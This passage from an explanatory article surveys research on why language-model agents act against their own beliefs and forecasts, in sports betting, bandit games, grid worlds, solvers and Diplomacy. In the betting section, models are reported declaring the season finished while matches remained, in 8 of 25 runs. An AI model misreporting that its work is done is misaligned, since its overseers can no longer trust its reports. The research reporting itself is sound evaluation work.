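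*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best fraction of the Kelly stake to bet as s² / (s² + τ²), where s² is the variance of the true advantages and τ² is the variance of the errors in estimating them. When the two variances are equal, the best fraction is one half, and betting the full Kelly stake produces no growth. The best fraction is one quarter when the error variance is three times the variance of the true advantages. In an efficient betting market, where true advantages are tiny, the best fraction may be close to zero.

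Fractional Kelly is equivalent to full Kelly with a more cautious probability estimate, as *Optimal Betting* (2025) also describes. At even money, a quarter-Kelly bettor who estimates a 55% chance of winning stakes the same fraction of the bankroll as a full-Kelly bettor who estimates 51.25%. An excessive stake can therefore count as a poor choice or as an overconfident belief, depending on whether the model should have corrected the stake or the probability.

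### Every model lost money on average

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times, with reasoning at its highest setting. The log-loss gap in the table is how much worse the model's probabilities did than the market's, by the logarithmic score, on the bets the model placed. The rubric score measures how sophisticated the strategy would seem to experts.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Average bets | Log-loss gap | Rubric score |
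|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | 0.016 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | 0.016 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | 0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | 0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | 0.080 | 12.7% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. These figures replace those from an earlier version, which Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered. The earlier version had three runs for each of eight models, but some models could barely operate the environment. For example, two of Arcee Trinity's three runs never placed a bet.

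Luck mattered a lot in individual runs. GPT-5.4's best run made about £75 in profit, and a single bet on an outsider at odds of 10.0 in Arsenal's match against Aston Villa won £78. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance. The researchers simulated 50,000 seasons by resampling Claude's daily results, and about a third were profitable. The gap between these two models and Kimi K2.5 is much less likely to be due to chance. However, all the runs used the same matches, so five runs are less informative than five different seasons would be.

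Two people also had a week each to build a forecasting model. One, who had modelled football for two years, made 5.1% from 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. A program based on the Dixon–Coles method, a well-known football model from 1997, lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five language models. Based on the first person's probabilities, those 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, so the profit is weak evidence that anyone could reliably beat the bookmakers with the data provided.

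### The strategies and three attempts to improve them

Because one season's returns are noisy, Grady and colleagues also graded the strategies. They consulted people who had worked at quantitative betting funds and drew up 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. For example, a strategy earns one point for using Kelly staking, two for fractional Kelly, and one for a special method for newly promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average among the models, 26.5%, compared with 73.1% for the experienced human. The models almost entirely ignored the data on individual players.

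Runs with better strategies tended to have better results. About 55% of the runs that scored 5 points or fewer on the strategy rubric lost everything, compared with about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. Some of this link is built into the rubric, which gives points for careful staking.

The researchers then tried two ways to help Claude Opus 4.6, with three runs for each. First they gave it a long research report and more than 30 papers on football forecasting and betting. Claude read the report but not all of the papers, and mainly responded by using Dixon–Coles models more often. Its sophistication score did not rise. In the second attempt, they replaced their agent framework, the software that lets the model take actions and manages its memory, with Anthropic's Claude Code. The average final bankroll fell in both attempts.

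Giving Claude the rubric itself worked better. Its sophistication score rose to 55.0% and its average loss fell to 0.7%, although it still did not follow every instruction. Claude could apply much of the advice when given a list of the steps that mattered, but it had not picked those steps out of the research papers. There were only three runs, so the improvement in returns could be partly luck.

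### From a bad forecast to a bad bet

Claude's first bets in one run show how an error in estimating a probability affects the size of a bet. Burnley, newly promoted, were playing Manchester City, the reigning champions. The bookmakers' odds of 8.0 implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, but Claude's program estimated 40.1%. Full Kelly staking would have put 32% of the bankroll on Burnley. The program used quarter Kelly and bet £17, about 8% of the bankroll, plus £11 on two other outcomes of the same match, and all three bets lost.

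Quarter Kelly reduced the loss, but at a true chance of 12.5% the right stake was zero. The team had little recent data in the top division, so a forecast more than three times the market's was much more likely to be an error than a good bet. After the loss, Claude worked out that its program relied too heavily on how often home teams win. It built a new one that blended its forecasts with the bookmakers' odds, and the bankroll recovered from a low of £135 to £219.

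Programs like this tend to bet on their own mistakes, because they bet where they disagree most with the market. In one GPT-5.4 run, the program's log loss was 0.974, only 0.003 worse than the market's 0.971. On the bets GPT-5.4 placed across its runs, the average gap was 0.016, about five times as large. The two gaps cover different sets of matches, but betting on the largest disagreements would produce a difference in this direction.

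Promoted teams caused trouble in nearly every run, and in 22 of 25 runs the model had no general method for handling them. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so the match data contained no Premier League results for the club. One GLM-5 run recognised on the first day that the apparent advantage in a Luton match came from missing data and added a rule to skip Luton, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams. A Kimi K2.5 program used Sheffield United's win rate over three decades to calculate an expected profit of 233% from backing the club, which was by then bottom of the league.

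Claude sometimes noticed that a forecast for Burnley was implausible but bet on it anyway, reasoning that it should follow its program. Grady and colleagues present this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. They contributed to it by forbidding bets based on intuition and threatening to remove the bankroll in their instructions. Claude could still have changed the program's rule, as GLM-5 did for Luton. The belief-action gap here is between the bets and what Claude itself believed, since the bets were consistent with the program's probabilities.

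Using the odds as data doesn't solve the problem either. One Gemini 3.1 Pro run trained its program on only five columns of bookmakers' odds, so its disagreements with the market were mostly noise, and it lost 63.6%. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that with fractional Kelly, a bettor's profit rises as the correlation between the bettor's estimates and the market's falls, if their other properties stay the same. A copy of the market is therefore a poor basis for betting, because a useful forecast has to contain information that the odds leave out.

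### Plans that the models did not carry out

Nearly all the models discussed the Kelly rule in their reasoning. In 9 of 25 runs, the models set stakes without the Kelly rule or any other principled method, and in 7 they wrote code for the rule but never used it when betting. GPT-5.4 discussed the rule at length and then staked fixed percentages, typically 4% to 8% of its bankroll.

Some of the losses belong in the optimisation residual because the models' stakes did not follow from their forecasts. In one run, Gemini changed its rule to accept bets with an expected loss of up to 10% by its own forecasts, and went bankrupt. In another, the model placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, worth 38% of its bankroll in total, and never recovered. In one of Kimi's runs, the model overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet.

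Other losses had little to do with either forecasting or choosing. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly, but after a long series of actions it produced about fifty garbled commands in a row. One of them placed £251, or 98% of the bankroll, on a match between Burnley and Luton. The bankroll had been about 16% above its starting level. In 8 of 25 runs, the model declared the season finished while matches remained, and one Kimi run did so 39 times.

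GLM-5 explained its losses unusually well but was unusually poor at acting on those explanations. In one run it wrote three critiques of its own strategy but never changed the program to fix the problems it had found. It correctly blamed a fixed 25% probability for draws and an exaggerated home advantage, noting that teams given a 40% chance of winning at home had won only about 30% of the time.

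Runs in which the model kept updating its program lost 11.1% on average, compared with 49.6% for runs with partial updating and 70.0% for runs with none. Stronger models updated more often, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of updating. Claude's most profitable run never adapted. One of the most elaborate GPT-5.4 runs kept switching to whichever of four betting rules had earned the most so far, and it lost 32.9%. Of Gemini's five runs, the only one that retrained its program made 33.7% and the other four lost 91% on average, but the profitable run could have been lucky.

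### How much was a failure of choice?

Grady and colleagues conclude that the models lost money mainly because their forecasts were weak, and that poor risk management made the losses worse. The log-loss gaps support the first conclusion. Every model's probabilities were worse than the market's on the bets it placed, and ranking the models by returns gives the same order as ranking them by forecast quality.

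Beating this market was also very hard. The bookmakers' margin was 5.3%, so a bettor with no special knowledge would lose about 5% of each stake on average. The odds came from just before kick-off, so the bookmakers may have known the line-ups, which the models did not. A careful agent could reasonably have found no profitable bets all season.

Such an agent could have bet a penny on each matchday, risking £1.20 in total, or about 0.5% of the bankroll. This policy ignores every forecast, but it would have beaten the average result of every model in the main comparison. A policy that ignored forecasts would also have beaten the models' own choices in the abstention experiments. The models could have checked whether they had an edge without risking money, by comparing their forecasts with the odds after each matchday. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that its program could not beat the market, and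 it made penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

The size of the stakes therefore determined much of the losses. A bettor with no skill who stakes 1% of the bankroll on each of 202 bets, the number Claude averaged, would expect to lose about 10% to the margin over the season. At 5% on each of 360 bets, Gemini's average number, the expected loss is about 60%. These figures assume only average luck and no knowledge beyond the odds, yet they are close to the two models' actual losses of 11% and 66%.

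The growth identity gives a rough estimate of how much small stakes helped. The log-loss gap estimates how fast a full-Kelly bettor's bankroll would shrink per bet at odds without a margin. Claude's gap of 0.016 over 202 bets adds up to 3.2, which would leave about 4% of the bankroll. Claude kept 89% on average, mainly because it staked a small fraction of the Kelly amount. Its forecasts on the bets it placed were no better than GPT-5.4's.

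Grady and colleagues do not report what a fixed staking rule would have earned from each run's forecasts, so readers cannot separate belief loss from optimisation residual more fully, and for runs that bet without a forecast it would be impossible to do so. They also cannot say how a model would have behaved if it had not been required to bet. That requirement may have suggested to the model that it was supposed to bet in earnest.

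The models' poor forecasting here may not extend to other forecasting tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro made some of the worst forecasts, but it improved on prediction-market prices in the tests by Gu and colleagues, and its World Cup forecasts stayed close to the bookmakers'. In those tests it gave its probabilities directly, using current information from the web or other sources. Here it had to build a forecasting program from historical data and keep it working for a whole season. All five models date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these returns are not a guide to how the best current models would do.

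## Small worlds where the best action is known

In small artificial worlds, researchers can compute the best action, or at least a very good one, and compare it with a model's knowledge and actions. They can't determine the right bet in most KellyBench matches, because the teams' true chances are unknown.

### Buttons with unknown payouts

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic problem called the multi-armed bandit. A player faces several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far is usually a decent choice. Pressing another may give less now, but it could reveal a better button for the remaining presses.

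A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. Each button's score is its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the player presses the button with the highest score. In the simple version that Schmied and colleagues use for their training examples, a button that has been pressed n times gets a bonus of 1/√n.

| Button | Presses so far | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
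|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Green | 0 | – | – | infinite |

An untried button has an infinite score, so the player presses green first. If green gives a reward of 0.20, its score becomes 1.20, and the player presses blue next, even though red has the highest average reward.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 presses. To measure "knowing", they counted the reasoning as correct if the model's calculation gave the right button the highest score, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. To measure "doing", they called a press optimal if the button had the highest score of all, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried.

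The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. In those cases, the model took the optimal action only 21% of the time and the greedy one 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Under these definitions, a greedy action can differ from the optimal one only while some button is still untried. In the greedy cases, then, the correct reasoning led to an untried button, but the model pressed one it had already tried. Some of the remaining 21%, which were neither optimal nor greedy, may be formatting failures, because the software pressed a random button when it found no valid choice in the reply.

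The test clearly shows that the model's actions departed from its own calculations. It is less clear how much this hurt its performance, because UCB is not the best possible policy for a short game. With 20 buttons, UCB uses 20 of the 50 presses to try each button once. In those games, the 9B and 27B models did not follow UCB and had lower total regret than UCB did.

### Greediness and copying

The models also explored too little when the prompt didn't mention UCB, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. In games with ten buttons, the 9B and 27B models tried 65% of them on average and the 2B model 40%, with hardly any new ones after the tenth press. When they didn't write out their reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Rewording the game so that the options had numbers instead of colours led the 27B model to try almost 90% of them, although the payoffs worked in the same way.

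The smallest model also tended to copy earlier presses. The researchers took short game histories, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded which button the model favoured next. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when another had paid better. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and was greedy instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this "frequency bias" comes from the initial training on text, which teaches a model to continue patterns.

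When the models had to try every button once at the start, the 27B model performed almost as well as UCB. It could pick a good button once it had seen the reward from each one, so its main weakness was gathering that information.

The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat reasoning and actions that earned high rewards. Regret fell for both. The share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Its tendency to copy fell from 70% to 35% of choices when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but remained strong when there were many more. Adding a reward during training for each new button the model tried raised the share tried from 50% to 70%, so training on the game's rewards alone had left the model exploring too little.

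Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27B model but report training results for the two smaller ones. All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The researchers expect the findings to carry over to larger models but did not test any. Frequency bias nearly disappeared at 27B, which shows that at least one of the faults fades with size.

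### Reading beliefs and values from a network

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's beliefs in its internal activity instead of its written calculations. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key. The model then reasoned and moved one cell. Nothing was hidden or random, so a simple program could find the shortest route from each of the 142 possible states. The model made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

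To estimate beliefs, the researchers trained probes, small programs that predict a fact from a network's activity. The probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers combined these predictions into a probability for each state. To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from choices. It gives every state a value so that the model's actual moves tend to lead to higher-valued states.

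Write Q(s, a) for the value of the state that action a leads to from state s. E is the average over states, weighted by the estimated belief, and max picks the best action a′. If the model takes action a, then

Expected regret = E[max Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

Belief-action gap = max E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

Value of perfect information = E[max Q(s, a′)] − max E[Q(s, a′)]

Expected regret is the sum of the belief-action gap and the value of perfect information. Suppose the probes give a 0.7 probability that the agent is in one cell and a 0.3 probability that it is in another. Moving up is worth 10 from the first cell and 2 from the second, while moving right is worth 4 from the first and 8 from the second. On average, moving up is worth 7.6 and moving right 5.2. An agent that learned its cell before moving could expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. If the model moves right, the belief-action gap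 is 7.6 − 5.2 = 2.4, the value of perfect information is 9.4 − 7.6 = 1.8, and the expected regret is 2.4 + 1.8 = 4.2.

The belief-action gap does not use the true state, unlike the split into belief loss and optimisation residual. A model that chose the best action given a false belief would therefore have a gap of zero.

The researchers calculated these quantities for moves the model made without reasoning and for those it made after reasoning. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. The last two columns cover only states that were not in the probes' training data.

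| Quantity | All, before | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by 43%, so the moves became more consistent with the beliefs the probes found, but those beliefs also became vaguer. In new states, the position probe's best guess was within one cell of the truth 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% afterwards. The model may not have lost track of its position, because the grid was still in the prompt and the model could look up its position again.

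The value estimates are the weakest part of the method. With four possible moves, random guessing would correctly predict 25% of the moves made. The inferred values predicted 29% of the moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after it. When a move looks inconsistent, the inferred values may be wrong. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the better fit after reasoning may partly explain the smaller gap.

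The fit improved greatly when the researchers replaced the model's own moves with the shortest-route moves. In a separate grid with four rooms, the same change raised prediction accuracy from 45% to 96%. Okcu and colleagues infer that the network's activity contains a clearer ranking of the moves than its behaviour shows. But shortest-route moves are also more regular than a language model's choices, so they should be easier to predict from any good record of the agent's position.

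### A choice that settles halfway

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how 1,276 of the decisions formed. They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. The model's final move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed about six times on average before it settled, typically 49% of the way through. When a clear decision appeared in the written reasoning, it usually came about 520 tokens (words or parts of words) after the preference had settled.

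A monitor could not safely stop the model at that point, because it can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the move the model eventually chose already had a probability above 0.9, its preference changed at least once more in 9% of cases.

Changes in the model's beliefs rarely explained these changes of preference. For 46 decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model six questions: whether there was a wall on each of the agent's four sides, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer becoming right or wrong. The preference switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct.

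However, these questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings. A model can locate the nearest walls correctly and still be wrong about which way is shorter, which would be an error of prediction. In the three clearest failures to use a belief, the model moved into a wall that it correctly reported when asked, but three cases are too few for a good estimate of how often this happens.

The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. In one test, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. The move that matched the borrowed reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally made on that grid. Adding one sentence that called the second-choice move correct also often changed the choice. It did so every time when the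 eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

Changing the network's activity directly had much less effect. A probe could predict fairly well from that activity how settled the choice was. But when the researchers pushed the activity towards a particular move, the model chose that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push. Information that a probe can decode may therefore have little effect on the decision, although other kinds of edit might have worked better. All of these results come from one model, and the main ones come from a single grid.

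### Giving the model's probabilities to a solver

A simpler approach is to let a program make the decisions with the model's own probabilities, as the outside rule did in RiskEval. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) did this in a simulated world where a coding agent has to finish a task as quickly as possible. Each move takes some minutes and has uncertain results.

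The program uses dynamic programming, which starts from the end of the task and works backwards. Suppose an agent thinks that its code has a 70% chance of being right. Submitting wrong code costs 30 minutes, a test takes 5 minutes, and repairing a fault that the test finds takes another 10. Submitting now costs 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes on average. Testing first costs 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 minutes, so it is better. The program can then use the 8 minutes as the cost of reaching this state when it compares earlier moves. The general rule, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

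V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the lowest expected cost of finishing from state s, c(s, a) is the cost of move a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the move leads to state s′.

Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description of the world and estimated all the probabilities in one pass. Vatsa and Eiers ran the solver once with these estimates and once with the true probabilities. They also had Claude models choose the moves themselves.

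| How the moves were chosen | Expected minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Solver with the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Solver with the model's probabilities | 29.94 |
| Model choosing after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Model choosing by quick judgement | 32.96 |

The belief loss measured against this solver was zero, and the extra 3.02 minutes from quick judgement were all optimisation residual. The model's estimates, like forecaster B's estimate of frost, didn't have to be exact for the belief loss to be zero. The model's quick choices matched those of the solver with the true probabilities in only 54% of states but added only 10% to the time taken, so many of the differences must have added little time or occurred in states the agent seldom reached.

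This example clearly shows good probabilities alongside worse choices, but its world has only 46 reachable states. Claude also wrote that world, including its true probabilities, which may have made them unusually easy for another Claude model to guess. The description listed the relevant states, which a real task would not do. An older model, Claude Opus 5, made the choices after reasoning, so Opus 5.5 might have done better than 32.21 minutes. A version of the solver that also tracked the world's hidden facts needed only 27.9 minutes, so the solver's policy was not the best possible.

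### Where the solver helped less

In their main experiments, Vatsa and Eiers built a "Bellman language model", in which an ordinary program makes the moves that a solver has worked out in advance and a language model handles the situations that the program doesn't cover. One test simulated a telephone company's help desk, where an agent has to find out why a customer can't send picture messages.

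Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, solved 31 of 114 cases on its own. In 76 of its 83 failures, it handed the customer to a human when the solver's policy still called for another move. Like Gemma, which left buttons untried, it stopped looking too early. Giving it the solver's checklist raised the number of solved cases to 69, and letting the program carry out the moves raised it to 102.

This gain came mainly from the program working through all the checks rather than from better use of probabilities, because the program still solved 97 cases when it made the checks in random order. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, solved 111 cases without help, so it had almost no room to improve on this task.

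Another test used records from the software developer Mozilla and again involves a decision threshold. When a software test fails, the cause may be a real fault in a recent change or a temporary glitch. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours, undoing a harmless change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour. If b is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure wastes 2b hours on average and undoing the change wastes 1 − b. Ignoring the failure therefore takes the least time on average when b is below 0.125, undoing the change does when b is above 0.75, and asking a person does in between.

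At first, the program's highest probabilities were slightly too high. Of the cases where it undid changes, 72% were real faults, just below the 75% needed. Calibrating how it weighed the evidence lowered the average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prices and probabilities, averaged $13.23, as did a simple rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person. The comparison covers only 169 failures, too few to show that the solver was worse than the simple rule, but it gives no sign that the model lost money by choosing for itself. The solver did better on a larger set with partly simulated results, which Vatsa and Eiers don't count as evidence because a simulation can favour the solver.

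### Supplying the probabilities

If a model doesn't weigh probabilities unless it sees them, putting them in the prompt should improve its choices. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the paper's simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can guess a box or first check one, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor between 0 and 1.

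For example, suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount factor is 0.2. Guessing the second box immediately has an expected reward of 0.68. Even a successful check would reduce the prize to 0.2, so checking can't be worthwhile. With reasoning turned off, the model checked the least likely box, then the second, and then guessed the third. That plan has an expected reward of about 0.05.

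The table gives the averages for 100 such problems.

| Probabilities supplied | Reasoning | Agreement with the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | On | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | Off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | On | 94% | 0.625 |

The reference policy earned 0.649. A model without the probabilities could not have matched it reliably, so the first two rows are not evidence of a knowing-doing gap. The third row is, because the model had everything it needed and still chose badly until the researchers let it reason. The model's success in the last row suggests that the size of the calculation matters. The three-box problem requires only a few comparisons, whereas a good policy for the simulated coding world has to link dozens of states.

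The reference policy isn't always optimal, although the researchers treat it as if it were. The policy guesses when the most likely box's probability is above the discount factor and otherwise checks that box. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.6, it would check first, for an expected reward of 0.48, although guessing at once would give 0.50. The 94% therefore measures agreement with a good rule, which is not quite the same as making the best choice.

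In more realistic tasks, someone has to estimate the probabilities first. In one task, the model could answer an obscure factual question directly or search for a document. Searching multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65. It is worthwhile when the chance of success with a document, multiplied by the discount factor, is at least as high as the chance without one. If a document gives a 58% chance and the discount factor is 0.5, the model should search only if its own chance is 29% or less.

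The model's stated confidence was useless for this comparison until the researchers corrected it, reducing its calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03. With the corrected numbers in the prompt, the model searched more when the penalty for searching was lower. But its average reward across 1,000 questions rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the last task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code straight away, and the file's name gave hints. After reinforcement learning without explicit probabilities, the model always tested first, even when the penalty for running the code was relatively low. Ding and colleagues then trained it with probabilities from a small program that predicted the format from the name. With this training, the model adapted to the penalties, and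 its average reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259. The gain was statistically clear at two of the four penalty settings.

The trained model's reward also depended on how accurate the probabilities were. When the researchers gave it equal probabilities for every format, its reward fell to 0.251. When they assigned 95% to a wrong format, its reward fell to 0.203, because the model acted on those probabilities and needed more attempts to read the file.

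## Choosing actions by simulating their outcomes

In the simulated coding task, a solver could work backwards through all 46 reachable states. Most tasks have far too many states for that. An agent with a predictive model can instead look ahead from its current state. It proposes a few actions, predicts the outcome of each, and takes the one with the best predicted outcome.

If a program makes the final comparison, the choice always follows from the predictions, so the belief-action gap is zero and any regret relative to the best candidate is belief loss. But the agent is searching for the highest prediction, and that prediction may be the highest because of an error.

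### Planning in Diplomacy

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of planning on the board game Diplomacy in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. In each round they write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A program that applies the rules can calculate the next board exactly from everyone's orders, so a player is uncertain about the next board only because they don't know what the other six will do.

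The researchers trained small open models on records of human games and also tested two OpenAI models without extra training. The trained Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when given every player's orders. When given only one player's orders, it was correct 21% of the time, and less than 2% in rounds of movement, where units fight. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 41% to 8%. Using larger models or adding a record of earlier rounds barely narrowed the gap.

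Next, an agent used such predictions to play from 200 starting positions. Before each round of movement, DipNet, an older program that imitates human players, proposed up to ten sets of orders. The language model predicted the next board for each set, and the agent played the set with the most predicted supply centres, plus a small bonus for surviving units. DipNet also controlled the six opponents.

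When the language model received the opponents' actual orders, the agent gained more centres as the number of candidates rose. With ten candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on 320,000 recorded rounds did almost as well as the rules program. When the same model received only the agent's own orders, extra candidates barely helped. In a further run with up to 32 candidates, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept growing, but the actual gain did not.

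Real players don't see their opponents' orders in advance, so they couldn't be expected to match the first result. But it shows that some candidates were better than others and that the selection rule could find them when the predictions were good.

In another test, DipNet played the agent's side for ten rounds from each of 500 starting positions, with the language model simulating the game. Ni and colleagues then replayed the same orders in the real game. A plan succeeded if the agent ended with at least as many centres as it started with.

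| Model | Opponents' orders | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | unknown | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | unknown | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | known | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | known | 41.0% | 41.4% |

DipNet succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played the real game directly. Part of the fall on replay comes from the test's design, since the replayed orders were fixed while the opponents responded to the true board. But that cannot explain why DipNet's success rate was 18 points higher in the simulations, at 83%. Nobody had picked these plans from a list of alternatives, so the predictions must have been too favourable on average. One possible reason is that the simulations left out attacks that the models could not predict.

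Errors also built up over several rounds. Qwen3-8B scored 55 out of 100 for placing units correctly when it was given only one player's orders and predicted five rounds from its own earlier predictions. It scored 87 when it was given the true board before each round.

An equal bias in favour of every candidate would raise the predicted gain by the same amount however many candidates there were, so it can't explain why the gain grows as candidates are added.

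### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent compares three plans that are all worth zero. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent takes the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.85, but the plan is still worth zero. This gap grows with the number of plans. The example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006).

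| Number of equal plans | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0 |

Each individual estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one introduces bias, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its error is positive.

Plans usually differ in value. If their true values and the errors in the estimates follow normal distributions with variances s² and τ², the chosen plan's true advantage over the average plan is, on average, s² / (s² + τ²) times its estimated advantage. The same fraction gave the best share of a Kelly stake to bet. If both variances equal 1, the best of ten plans has an average estimated advantage of 2.18 and an average true advantage of 1.09. Considering more candidates is still worthwhile in that case, but brings only half the predicted gain.

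In Diplomacy, the real gain hardly rose when the opponents' orders were unknown, which suggests that the differences the model predicted between candidates were mostly error. A separate test also suggests this. When Ni and colleagues replaced a player's orders with others that led to exactly the same next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board 60% of the time. Including the opponents' orders lowered this rate to 29%, but it raised GPT-6 Sol's rate from 40% to 83%, partly because GPT-6 Sol could give different predictions for the same prompt.

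In their *Correction to* that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment is smaller when the plans' true values are further apart. A plan that is far better than the rest will usually be chosen even if its value is underestimated.

A model can be well calibrated over all the options and still be too optimistic about the ones it selects. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that large, false benefits can appear even when the underlying models are accurate, stable and well calibrated. They examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*, and all but two used an evaluation method with this flaw.

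*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) gives a limit on how much value an agent can lose by choosing the wrong plan. If every plan's estimated value is within ε of its true value, and the search finds a plan whose estimate is within δ of the highest, then the chosen plan is worth at most 2ε + δ less than the best one. The error ε counts twice because the agent may undervalue the best plan by ε and overvalue the chosen one by ε. For example, an agent would choose a plan worth 8.2 but estimated at 9.2 over a plan worth 10 but estimated at 9.1. It would lose 1.8, even though neither estimate is off by more than 1.

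A more thorough search reduces δ but doesn't change ε. The limit also requires ε to cover every plan the search might reach, including plans unlike anything in the test data. A low average error on past cases doesn't guarantee that.

### Advisers in a strategy game

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in FreeCiv, the strategy game that Lee and colleagues used to test forecasts of extreme outcomes. The models forecast the future of simulated civilisations, inferred hidden facts such as how aggressive a rival was, and predicted the effects of changes such as the gift of a technology. Some of the models then advised a player.

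The player, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, could revise its plan once at one point in each of 36 games, either alone or after receiving forecasts and advice from one of four models. Li and colleagues ran every plan four times for 20 turns. In the table, the first three columns of percentages show how far each adviser got from a baseline score towards an estimated ceiling. The gain is the advised plan's game score minus the score of the plan that Flash-Next reviewed alone.

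| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Effects of changes | Gain in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

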